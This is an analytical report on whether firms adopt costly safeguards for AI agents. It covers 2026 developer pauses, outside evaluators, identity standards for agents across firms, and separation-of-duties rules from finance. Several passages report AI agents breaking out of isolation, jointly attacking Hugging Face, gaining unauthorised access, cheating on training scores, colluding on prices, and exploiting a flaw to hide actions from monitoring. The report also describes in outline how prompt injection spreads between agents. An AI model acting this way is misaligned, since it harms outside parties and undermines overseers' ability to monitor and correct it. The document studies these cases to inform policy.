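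Whether a penalty deters a firm also depends on how likely the penalty is. Seagate shipped over $1.1 billion worth of disk drives to the Chinese company Huawei without the required licences, and American regulators fined it $300 million. At a hypothetical 20% profit margin, Seagate would have earned about $220 million on those drives. A firm weighing only the fine against that profit would have held back if it thought the chance of being fined was above 73%. Lost customers and legal fees would lower that threshold.

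The firm that runs the agents may not bear the legal consequences of their advice. If the bank follows the organisation's advice, regulators will pursue the bank, and the consultancy will already have its fee. The consultancy might lose the client or be sued, but both are less certain than the fee. Legal risk can also lead firms to keep better records without changing their conduct, as when the organisation advised the bank to document its reasons for regulators.

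Shen and colleagues did not measure any of these legal or reputational costs, so their results can't show that a firm would profit from leaving its agents uncorrected. They do suggest that a firm has little reason to correct its agents when the harm is hard to see and a penalty is unlikely. The machine shop's unpaid invoice is an example, since few people would hear about it and the manufacturer keeps the cash in the meantime.

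## Do firms accept costly safeguards without being required to?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, paused some of their own training and testing to add safeguards, although no regulator had ordered them to. Most of the pauses followed a security incident and ended within weeks. They show that a developer will sometimes delay its own work for safety, but not whether it will keep doing so once public attention fades, or whether a firm like the manufacturer would do the same.

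### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them communicated with one another anyway, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

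No person had directed the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called it a "warning shot". The agents had also broken into some of OpenAI's own research systems, but OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. The losses therefore fell on OpenAI and third parties.

OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of its teams noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how important it was.

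OpenAI already had software to monitor its models' reasoning, but had not used it on these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The tests also ran without the protections that OpenAI gives customers in its products, even though the tests could hurt people outside the company. OpenAI had a reason to reduce the protections, since it wanted to measure what the models could do. When it later simulated the tests with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

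### What the developers gave up

After the incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from scores on its attempts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar figure. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI could also keep selling its existing models, so the pause mainly delayed future revenue.

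Monitoring is a continuing cost. OpenAI estimates that its expanded system adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors. OpenAI also expects staff to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

OpenAI also delayed its next model, Astra, because it could find and exploit security flaws, although Astra had played no part in the July incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing the release of one of its own models over such a risk. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then warned customers that its safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, and it planned to limit the most advanced security features to a small group of testers at first. Both measures can reduce sales while they are in place.

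Anthropic took similar steps after finding that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking ability and paused training in higher-risk environments (sets of tasks with a scoring method) for several weeks.

Anthropic's actions earlier in the year are better evidence of voluntary restraint because the company acted before it knew of these incidents. In February, it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that the model was learning to cheat on its scoring. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped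 developing most new features.

Anthropic had its own reasons to do this. It believed that well-resourced attackers might target Mythos, and that its access controls had not kept up with its growing use of agents. A model that has learned to cheat may also be less useful to customers. In this work, Anthropic overlooked tests run by outside partners, where the three incidents happened. Like OpenAI, it had protected its own systems more thoroughly than it had protected outsiders from its tests.

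### How long the steps lasted

Most of the costly steps were short:

| Step in 2026 | When it began | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic froze changes to training environments | April, before the incidents became public | About a month |
| Anthropic moved product engineers to security and related work | Spring, before the incidents became public | Until early summer for most teams |
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models it planned to release | After the Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
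| OpenAI held back its largest training run | After the Hugging Face incident | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments | After it found its own incidents | Several weeks for most |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | September, after a research model gained limited internet access | 11 days |
| OpenAI expanded its monitoring | After the Hugging Face incident | No announced end |

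A short pause in training can lead to lasting security improvements. During the September pause, OpenAI had agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training, without internet access, on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it also tightened its network restrictions. These fixes protect OpenAI's research as well as outsiders, so they may have offset part of the cost of the pause.

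Publicity seems to have influenced when the companies acted. Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. By then, Anthropic's earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Those incidents did not lead to pauses as prominent as those after the Hugging Face attack, though they may also have been less serious.

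### Promises without penalties

Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control it. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now publishes goals for security and other safety work in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

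Anthropic may still care about the risk despite dropping the promise. A developer that pauses alone loses business, and its pause may do little for safety if a less careful competitor takes its place. Anthropic also froze its training environments two months later, so it was still willing to accept some delay. But outsiders can no longer count on it to pause when a competitor is close behind, which is when it would lose the most by pausing. Anthropic wants a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together, which would reduce that loss.

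In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalty. President Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to a CNBC article carried by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The article also notes that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators or how much access they would have, so the accord does not show that firms will accept costly safeguards voluntarily.

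### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had promised earlier in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Such evaluators take up staff time and may publish findings that embarrass the company, though they don't directly slow a product down.

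Anthropic started giving a METR team this kind of access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its risk assessments, and that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo secured the right to tell the public about the limits on its work. Transluce, another of the four, will stay for six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

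The pilot gives evaluators less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such programmes and that it expects to deepen them over time (both reported in Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but agrees that it falls short of the pledge.

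Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation may also hold back. METR took no payment for its work on the Hugging Face incident, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose which dates METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says it stands by its conclusions and that OpenAI removed nothing important except where the report notes it. But it admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions.

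Employees may be cautious too. OpenAI fired three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

Even with these limits, outside reviewers have found problems. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

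### What happens when attention fades

Public attention can change whether a safeguard is profitable for a developer without changing the danger to anyone else. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and saves the developer $20 million in damage to its own systems. Just after an incident, it might also keep $40 million in business from customers and investors who would otherwise leave. The total benefit is $60 million, so the developer installs the safeguard. A year later, the reputational benefit may have fallen to $5 million. The developer would then save a net $25 million a year by removing the safeguard, even if outsiders still needed it as much as before.

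A developer that mainly wants to protect its own systems will keep its monitoring and isolation after press coverage fades, because attackers and faulty agents will still threaten its research. It will spend less on safeguards that help only people outside the company. This motive fits the steps Anthropic took in the spring and the gaps both companies left in their tests.

If developers adopt safeguards mainly to protect their reputations, they will make their broadest promises soon after an incident and narrow them later. OpenAI's promises about its evaluators followed this pattern between September and November, although a new programme might also start small for practical reasons. When the pilots end, OpenAI will have to decide whether to renew the agreements, probably with less press attention. If it renews them with wider access, reputation will seem a weaker explanation.

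Fear of regulation or lawsuits should keep safeguards in place for as long as officials might act. Members of Congress were discussing an AI Kill Switch Act, which an article from the Office of Rep. Lieu describes. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that 80 incidents showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI announced its evaluators that same week and linked them to the White House accord. But Altman had made his pledge two months earlier, so the lawsuit can't be the original reason. A developer driven by this fear would favour safeguards it can point to in court, and would probably cut back on them if the suit failed and Congress passed nothing.

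A developer sincerely concerned about the risk would act before the public notices a problem and continue afterwards. Anthropic's work in the spring and OpenAI's decision to delay Astra, which had not caused an incident, are some evidence of such concern. But a developer can act only on dangers it knows about, and Anthropic later acknowledged that its checks before release had not revealed such severe misbehaviour. Competition can also override concern, as the change to Anthropic's policy shows.

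The companies probably had several motives at once, and we can't tell from their public statements how much each one mattered. Self-protection and reputation best explain the timing and the gaps. The most informative evidence will be whether OpenAI still spends about 20% extra on monitoring after a long period without a public incident, and whether it keeps the parts of that monitoring that protect only other people.

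### Ordinary deployers

The manufacturer has less reason than OpenAI to worry about its reputation. An attack by hundreds of agents made international news, but even local papers probably won't report an unpaid invoice from a two-person machine shop. The shop is also unlikely to sue, and no evaluator is asking to work inside the manufacturer's accounts department.

Concern for others could still matter, since a purchasing manager who has known the shop's owner for years might correct the invoice out of decency. But she first has to learn about the error, and the purchasing system removes the phone calls in which she would have heard about it. Even Anthropic, with far more expertise, took about three months to notice its earliest incident. EMA's survey suggested that many deployers also lack complete records of what their agents have done.

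There is much less evidence that deployers limit their agents when doing so hurts their business than there is for developers. Most of EMA's respondents had accepted delays for security or governance reviews, but the survey does not show what prompted the reviews or whether respondents were protecting themselves or other people. By contrast, the software company that He and colleagues studied let more code through without human review as its output grew. A stronger example of voluntary restraint would be a deployer that withdrew a profitable agent because it was harming outsiders, before a journalist or lawyer became involved.

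Vendors also impose some costly safeguards on deployers. If the manufacturer runs its agents on Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, OpenAI's monitor can stop a task that looks unauthorised, and the manufacturer has to accept the interruption. That might protect a supplier whose bank details an agent is trying to change without permission. It would not help the machine shop, because the manufacturer authorised its order matcher to reject invoices with discrepancies.

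## Which safeguards can no firm install alone?

The manufacturer's suppliers may start using AI agents too, and some safeguards would then work only if both sides installed them. For example, the manufacturer could buy software that checks the identity of every agent sending it an invoice, but the software would be useless until suppliers gave their agents identities to check. So a firm may be willing to pay for a safeguard and still be unable to make it work alone. A mandate can then help by getting enough firms to act together, even if the safeguard would save each of them more than it costs.

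### One firm, shared rules or no rules

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute divide multi-agent systems into three tiers by the least governance that any two agents in the system share.

| Tier | Example | Why a firm might trust another agent | Who can install safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm governs every agent ("singular governance") | The manufacturer's five purchasing agents | The firm set the agent up itself | The firm |
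| Several firms share rules ("federated governance") | Agents of the manufacturer and its suppliers trade in a marketplace | The shared rules bind the agent's owner | Each firm for its own agents, and the members or the marketplace operator for what passes between them |
| Nobody governs the whole ("open environments") | An unknown agent emails the manufacturer an offer | It can verify the agent's claims, or it has no reason to | Each firm for its own agents, and joint efforts for the rest |

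A firm can change tier deliberately, by choosing where to use its agents, or by accident. If a supplier's agent sends a link and the manufacturer's agent follows it out of the marketplace, the shared rules no longer apply. To show how this could happen, Zenity Labs tricked an agent into opening a new chat connection through which an attacker could give it orders.

Agents of different firms rarely bargain with each other yet. Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers still use human negotiators. Much of Reid and colleagues' evidence comes from simulations, security demonstrations and older kinds of software, so it shows what could go wrong but not how often.

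### When several firms share rules

A shared system needs both an agreement that binds the firms and technology that carries their agents' messages and enforces some of the terms. The firms can write the agreement together, or a marketplace can set terms for everyone who trades there.

A structured handoff works inside one firm partly because the firm decides what each field means. Two firms may read the same field differently. Suppose a supplier's agent gives 30 June as the payment deadline, meaning the day the money must arrive. The manufacturer's payment preparer takes it as the day to send the money, so the payment arrives two days late and neither agent reports an error. The firms' agreement therefore has to define what the fields mean as well as the form.

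Mistakes are also harder to undo once another firm has acted on them. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer lets an agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer could have prevented this without the seller's help by having the agent check again before closing the deal. A cooling-off period would also help, but the buyer can't impose one, because the seller would have to agree that the deal could be cancelled.

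Attacks can spread from firm to firm if a hidden instruction tells each agent that reads it to pass it on. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers counted 506 attempts to plant instructions in 72 hours, though the count doesn't show how many worked. Each firm can filter what its own agents read. The marketplace could also label every piece of data with its origin, so firms could trace an attack to where it entered.

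Unlike these failures, collusion benefits the firms whose agents cause it. Pricing agents can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages, if each finds that the others match its price cuts. Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and others, which found that German petrol stations' profit margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the competitors adopted pricing software. That software didn't use language models, but agents built on language models have colluded in simulations. If suppliers' agents colluded against the manufacturer, no supplier would have a financial reason to stop them. A marketplace could suspend agents whose prices rise together, but it would first have to rule out innocent causes, such as higher steel prices.

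### When nobody governs the whole

Suppose the manufacturer gets an offer of cheap bolts from an agent it has never dealt with, and the quantity is wrong. The manufacturer can't tell whether the agent is faulty or dishonest, and its own agents may be bad at judging this too. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games, although the two sides are roughly evenly matched when competent humans play.

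Reviews from other agents are weak evidence because one party can create many identities that praise one another, which is called a Sybil attack. Security researchers could link the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 people. Running many agents isn't dishonest in itself, but it means a thousand good reviews might come from one person.

The manufacturer can treat every unknown agent as a possible attacker, limit what its own agents may spend with unknown ones, or restrict them to a few narrow tasks. But it can't, on its own, repair a public tool directory that someone has filled with malicious tools, or make a reputation system trustworthy. Reid and colleagues say these problems need joint work by firms, standards bodies and governments.

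### Proving whom an agent works for

Suppose an agent writes to the manufacturer that the machine shop has changed banks. Checking its identity would take three steps:

1. An issuer that both firms trust gives the shop's agent a digital credential that names the shop.
2. The agent signs its request with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, but only the holder of the key can produce it.
3. The manufacturer's software checks the signature, confirms that the credential is still valid, and confirms that the shop allows this agent to change its bank details.

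The shop can undermine the check without meaning to. NIST, the US government's standards agency, warned in August 2026 that people commonly share their own credentials with agents. If the shop's owner did this, the manufacturer could not tell whether she or her agent had made the request.

A marketplace can issue credentials to its members' agents, but the open internet has no widely trusted issuer for agents. A company that sells agents can identify its own, but has no commercial reason to identify anyone else's. Websites have Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service whose certificates let browsers check that they have reached the right site. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to organise an equivalent for agents, but none has taken this on.

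Withdrawing a credential is also difficult without a central body that everyone consults. Issuers can make credentials expire quickly, but that is inconvenient for agents that run for months.

A hijacked agent still has genuine credentials, so confirming its identity does not prove its intent. iProov, which sells identity checks, raised a similar concern at an industry conference, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. The manufacturer would still be wise to phone the shop before paying into a new account.

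### Joining two firms' records

When the order matcher rejects the machine shop's invoice three times, the shop records three submissions and the manufacturer records three rejections, perhaps under unrelated job numbers. The firms can match these records only if both agents log the same transaction number and each other's identity. Each firm then signs its part of the record so the other can detect later changes. The firms could exchange only the entries for a disputed invoice and keep the rest of their logs private.

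Reid and colleagues point out that a signature proves only that the firm vouched for its record of an action, not that the action happened. If the shop's record shows a corrected invoice and the manufacturer's does not, joining the records reveals the disagreement but doesn't show which record is right. A receipt signed by the order matcher would show that the invoice had arrived.

Competitors will sometimes share information if they all benefit. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank-messaging network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. The banks all wanted to catch the same criminals, but in a dispute over an unpaid invoice, a clear record that helps one firm often hurts the other.

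### Stopping agents at several firms

Suppose a thief plants false bank details in a supplier directory used by agents at 50 firms, and each firm starts sending the thief ten payments an hour. One firm notices after an hour and stops its own agents. If the other 49 take six more hours to find out, they will send another 2,940 payments. A halt shared by all 50 firms could prevent most of those payments.

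A marketplace could build a safeguard modeled on the circuit breakers that stop trading on stock exchanges. Its software might first slow the agents, then pause all of them if the problem continued. Reid and colleagues suggest keeping the triggers for some of these controls secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them.

Stopping agents across several marketplaces is much harder. Nobody has brought the operators together to agree on a method. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's business, so it might hesitate even during a real attack. False alarms would also do damage, since a day's halt could leave a small supplier unable to pay its staff.

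In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published ten practices for handling agents that act outside their instructions. One is to build ways to block or terminate agents quickly, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes them as voluntary. By following them, the manufacturer could stop its own agents, but its suppliers' agents would keep running.

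### When a voluntary standard is enough

Suppose identity checks cost each firm $20,000 a year and would save it $50,000 if all its trading partners took part. If only a share *s* of them take part, the firm saves $50,000 × *s*, so joining pays once *s* is above 40%. Below that level, each firm does better to wait, although each would gain $30,000 a year if they all joined. Above it, firms gain by joining, and each new member increases the gain for the rest. A voluntary standard can succeed if a marketplace or a few large buyers get enough firms to start. A temporary subsidy or a mandate could do the same, and firms would have little reason to leave once most of their partners had joined.

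Sometimes a firm gains by staying out of a shared safeguard, however many others join. Suppose agents from ten manufacturers can reserve scarce parts in a marketplace for free. By reserving more than it needs, each firm gains $3,000 a month and costs each of the other nine $500. If all ten do this, each gains $3,000 but loses $4,500, so each is $1,500 worse off. But a firm that stops alone gives up its $3,000 and still loses the $4,500.

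A voluntary promise to reserve less would probably fail. Reid and colleagues likewise argue that restraint by individual firms does not protect a shared resource, because less careful competitors take more of it. They cite simulations by Piatti and others in which language models sharing resources such as fisheries usually exhausted them quickly, although they could have used them sustainably.

The marketplace could solve the problem without a law by limiting reservations and suspending firms that exceed the limit. But it has less reason to act if it profits from the behaviour. A marketplace that takes a percentage of every sale, for example, may tolerate high prices as long as buyers don't leave. Regulators have a stronger case for stepping in when the marketplace profits from the behaviour, or when no marketplace exists to set rules.

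Of the three shared safeguards, identity is the most likely to spread voluntarily, because honest suppliers want to prove who they are and buyers can turn away agents that lack proof of identity. Joint records will be harder to establish because a firm that expects to be at fault gains by staying out. A firm would probably take part in a joint halt that stops thefts from its own account, but it might refuse to stop profitable agents that endanger only outsiders.

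Bargaining power also affects what firms adopt. The manufacturer can refuse invoices from agents without credentials, and most suppliers will get them, but the machine shop can't make the manufacturer sign its rejections. A voluntary standard could therefore spread in a form that protects large buyers from fraud but gives small suppliers no better evidence when an agent treats them badly.

### Agent standards in 2026

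Some technical standards for digital identity are already mature, but firms have not agreed on how to use them for agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, warns that "innovators may face a fragmented ecosystem" unless people trust agents and the agents can work together. The initiative supports industry-led standards, shared open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Reid and colleagues also worry that products from Microsoft, Amazon and Google may not work together if the companies adopt different standards.

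In the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a draft plan for NIST's work on identity. The plan drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. In October, NIST published ten principles, which include least privilege, logs that agents cannot alter, and a separate identity for each agent that others can trace to whoever launched it. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, and it has not yet published a practical guide with worked examples.

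Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said standards are normally much more mature when his team starts this kind of work. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that the identity systems AI agents rely on are still maturing. US government agencies also had no unified way to identify AI agents, an intelligence official said in August, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

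None of this NIST guidance is compulsory, though a customer or marketplace can require it by contract. Payment companies are already building their own systems. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made a purchase. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer, said legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules, and that lasting trust will require regulation. Credit card rules would not protect the manufacturer's bank transfers.

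Reid and colleagues identify gaps that neither single firms nor voluntary groups can close. They make no policy recommendations, but argue that shared infrastructure will be cheaper to build now than after agents are operating at scale. But an early law that required one of today's technical standards might lock in a method that doesn't meet NIST's principles. A law could instead require firms to make their agents identifiable to anyone the agents deal with, without specifying the method.

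## What would separation-of-duties rules from finance require of AI agents?

Banks and listed companies have had to separate duties for decades. Under their rules, the manufacturer would need one agent to prepare payments and another to release them, with separate logins, separately written instructions and different managers. A person would also have to approve large payments and new bank details. But lawmakers designed these rules to stop hidden losses, false accounts and runaway trading, so they would do little for the machine shop, which suffers because the manufacturer doesn't pay.

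### One trader with two jobs

Barings, a London bank, collapsed in February 1995 because of one employee, Nick Leeson. He traded futures for the bank in Singapore and also ran the office that settled those trades, which confirmed them, arranged payment and entered them in the books. Settlement staff would normally compare a trader's records with the exchange's and ask about any difference, but these staff worked for Leeson. He hid his losses in account 88888, while the London office kept sending him money without establishing what it was for. The losses reached about £827 million, more than the bank could cover, and the Dutch bank ING bought Barings for £1.

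Barings' internal auditors warned in 1994 that Leeson could override the controls because he ran both the front and back offices. The bank could have separated the jobs for the price of a few salaries, and it would have benefited most from doing so. Its managers left him in charge of both while he appeared to be making large profits. A firm can therefore reject a safeguard that would pay for itself because the people responsible for installing it like the results they are getting without it.

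Accountants usually divide a transaction into four duties: authorising it, handling the money, recording it, and comparing the record with an outside source such as a bank statement. No one should hold two of them for the same transaction. The manufacturer's five agents cover the first three, but none does the comparison.

### How separation became law

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. Larger companies also need an outside auditor's opinion, called an attestation, on those controls. The act doesn't list which duties to separate. Most companies use a framework from COSO, a group of accounting bodies. Under that framework, companies should separate incompatible duties or, if they have too few staff, find another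 control.

Trading rules are more specific. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5). It requires brokers that send orders to an exchange, for themselves or their customers, to have systems that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. The broker must keep direct control of these checks, so a customer who wants to trade faster can't loosen them.

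Since January 2018, EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has covered firms that trade by algorithm. It requires them to separate trading desks from risk control and compliance so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trades. A person designated by senior management must authorise each new or substantially changed algorithm. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately.

American bank regulators applied a similar idea, which they called "effective challenge", to the statistical models that banks use for tasks such as estimating loan losses. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the original 2011 guidance made effective challenge depend on a reviewer's incentives, competence and influence. The regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*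 now calls for reviewers with enough expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get changes made.

Those three conditions are a good test for an AI reviewer too. The manufacturer's payment releaser has the standing because it can stop a payment, and it may have the expertise. Its independence is doubtful if it runs on the same model as the payment preparer and follows instructions from the preparer's manager.

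### What the rules cost and what they prevented

In an SEC survey published in 2009, companies that needed an attestation reported that complying with Section 404 cost an average of $2.87 million a year before regulators relaxed the requirements in 2007, and $2.33 million afterwards. Smaller companies pay less in dollars but more in proportion to their size. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that when companies lost their exemption from attestation, their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%.

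The exemption lets researchers compare similar companies with and without an attestation. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above and below the original threshold of $75 million in publicly held shares. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but the cost of complying reduced the market value of small companies on balance.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) reached a more favourable result in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*. They estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of them wrongly reported that their controls were sound and so didn't repair them, which the researchers associate with $719 million in lower earnings. Share prices also took longer to reflect the bad news, which delayed a $935 million fall in market value. The $935 million is mostly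 a transfer, since investors who sold during the delay gained what the buyers lost.

Iliev studied the first years, when compliance cost most, while Ge and colleagues studied a period that began after regulators had relaxed the rules. If the later estimates are right, attestation would have paid for itself across the exempt companies as a group. Yet few exempt companies buy it voluntarily. Most have sound controls and would gain little, and those with bad controls may not know it or may not want an auditor to find out. The estimates depend on the researchers' inferences about which companies misreported. Neither study measures harm to suppliers.

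Knight Capital, a large American broker, shows how a firm can fail with a rule already in force. On 1 August 2012, about a year after brokers had to comply with the market access rule, Knight was trading with new software that a technician had installed on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders triggered an old function that kept trading after it had filled them. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

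According to the SEC's order of October 2013, Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. Its capital limits weren't connected to the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alarms and nobody acted on them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, the first penalty under the rule.

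Knight's fine was about one thirty-eighth of its trading loss, so the risk of losing money already gave it a far stronger reason to be careful than the rule did, but it lacked a control that worked. The case shows that a mandate for "controls" needs someone to test whether they cover the real danger. The rule may still be useful, because orders that a broker blocks don't make the news.

### The rule in the purchasing system

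To separate two agents, the manufacturer has to separate four things they might share.

Each agent needs its own login, and the bank portal must refuse to release a payment if the request comes from the login that drafted it. Neither agent may have access to the other's login. If one harness runs both agents and can use either login, a fault in the harness undoes the separation.

The agents also need separate instructions. The payment releaser should receive the original invoice and order, not the payment preparer's summary, and should be instructed to look for reasons not to pay. If the preparer can add text to the releaser's instructions, it can argue for the payment it prepared.

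Different managers should be responsible for the agent that makes payments and the agent that can stop them. A purchasing manager whose bonus depends on fast payment shouldn't write the rules for the agent that stops payments. At Barings, hiring more settlement clerks would not have helped while they all reported to Leeson. An engineer who can change both agents creates the same problem, so a second person should approve each change, as a second technician could have done at Knight.

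Whether the agents need different models depends on what they approve. The invoice reader and the order matcher can reasonably share a model, because neither can move money and later steps check their work. The case for separate models is stronger for the payment preparer and the payment releaser.

| Action | Who proposes it | Who approves it | What the two may not share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payment | Payment preparer | Payment releaser | Login, instructions, model, manager |
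| Payment above $50,000 | Payment preparer | Payment releaser, then a person in finance | Login, instructions, model, manager |
| New supplier or new bank account | Records agent | A person who phones the supplier | Login, manager |
| Second rejection of the same invoice | Order matcher | A person outside purchasing | Manager |
| Change to an agent's permissions, instructions or limits | An engineer | A second person in finance | Login, manager |

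The manufacturer would also need a program or a clerk, with no part in making payments, to compare the bank statement with the supplier files each day.

This arrangement need not take much staff time. Suppose that each day the manufacturer has one bank account change that takes 20 minutes to check, twelve large payments that take five minutes each, and eight second rejections that take ten minutes each. Staff would spend two hours and 40 minutes on these checks, about half the time it would take to glance at every payment.

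The manufacturer would adopt most of the requirements in the table out of self-interest, because they protect its own money, but the fourth row is an exception. Separation-of-duties rules in finance treat paying or trading as the dangerous act, so a manufacturer that copied them closely would let the order matcher reject invoices alone.

### Why two copies of one model are not two people

Separation of duties works among people partly because a thief needs an accomplice who is willing to steal, trusts the thief and will risk prison. Two copies of a model can let a theft through without any such agreement. If a forged letter leads the copy preparing a payment to accept a supplier's new bank details, it may lead the copy releasing the payment to accept them for the same reasons, even if the two never exchange a message.

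The size of the effect depends on how closely their errors are related. If each agent misses a forgery with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), both miss it with probability

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

Suppose two agents check the same letters and each misses 2% of forgeries. If their errors are unrelated, 4 out of every 10,000 forgeries will get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 102 will, about 25 times as many. An attacker can also test forged letters on a copy of the model until one works, which pushes the correlation for that letter towards 1.

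Switching one agent to another developer's model should make the agents' errors less correlated, though Kim and others found that different models often agree on wrong answers. A firm may also have few models to choose from. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) recommends varied components and independent auditors for AI in finance, and warns that the industry depends heavily on a limited set of outside models.

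Giving the second agent different evidence may matter more than running it on a different model. If both agents see only the forged letter, both can be fooled even when their models are unrelated. A phone call to the supplier, a delivery record from the warehouse or a purchase order that a person signed gives the second agent evidence the forger didn't write. Instructions also matter, since the coding agents in Shen and colleagues' experiment approved poor work when it passed the existing tests.

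### Harmless permissions that combine

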